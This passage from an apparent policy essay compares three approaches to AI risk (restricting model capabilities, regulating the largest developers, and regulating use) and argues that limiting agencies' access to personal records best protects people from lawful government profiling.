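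Anderljung and Hazell largely agree about fraudulent emails, though they would still keep advanced models on their owners' servers so that the owners could investigate suspicious users. The main disagreement is over capabilities for which no good filter exists at a later stage, and over how long it would take to build one. The slow repair of software flaws found by AI favors restrictions, but Moonshot's limited success in removing its model's hacking skill counts against them.

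A third group would regulate the companies. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that the few developers that spend the most on AI research should face special rules on how they manage risk across everything they do. Regulators would not have to define a dangerous model or list every forbidden use, but the rules would do little about a police department that buys an ordinary product.

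Sania and colleagues' 2026 comparison adds evidence on that last problem. They chose to study how organisations ran their systems instead of what the technology could do, and much of what they found came from how the systems were run, such as agencies taking over administrative records for policing. That supports people who want to regulate use. But they also found gaps in regulation and staff who ignored the safeguards, which is how rules on use usually fail.

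Most people debating AI models imagine the user as a criminal. Email filters can protect people from fraudsters, and the police can arrest the fraudsters, but neither helps someone whose own government is making a lawful search. Limiting the model does little for that person either, because profiling relies on ordinary office skills. Restricting the records an agency can get is more practical, because an agency that never bought someone's location history can't ask any model to summarize it.
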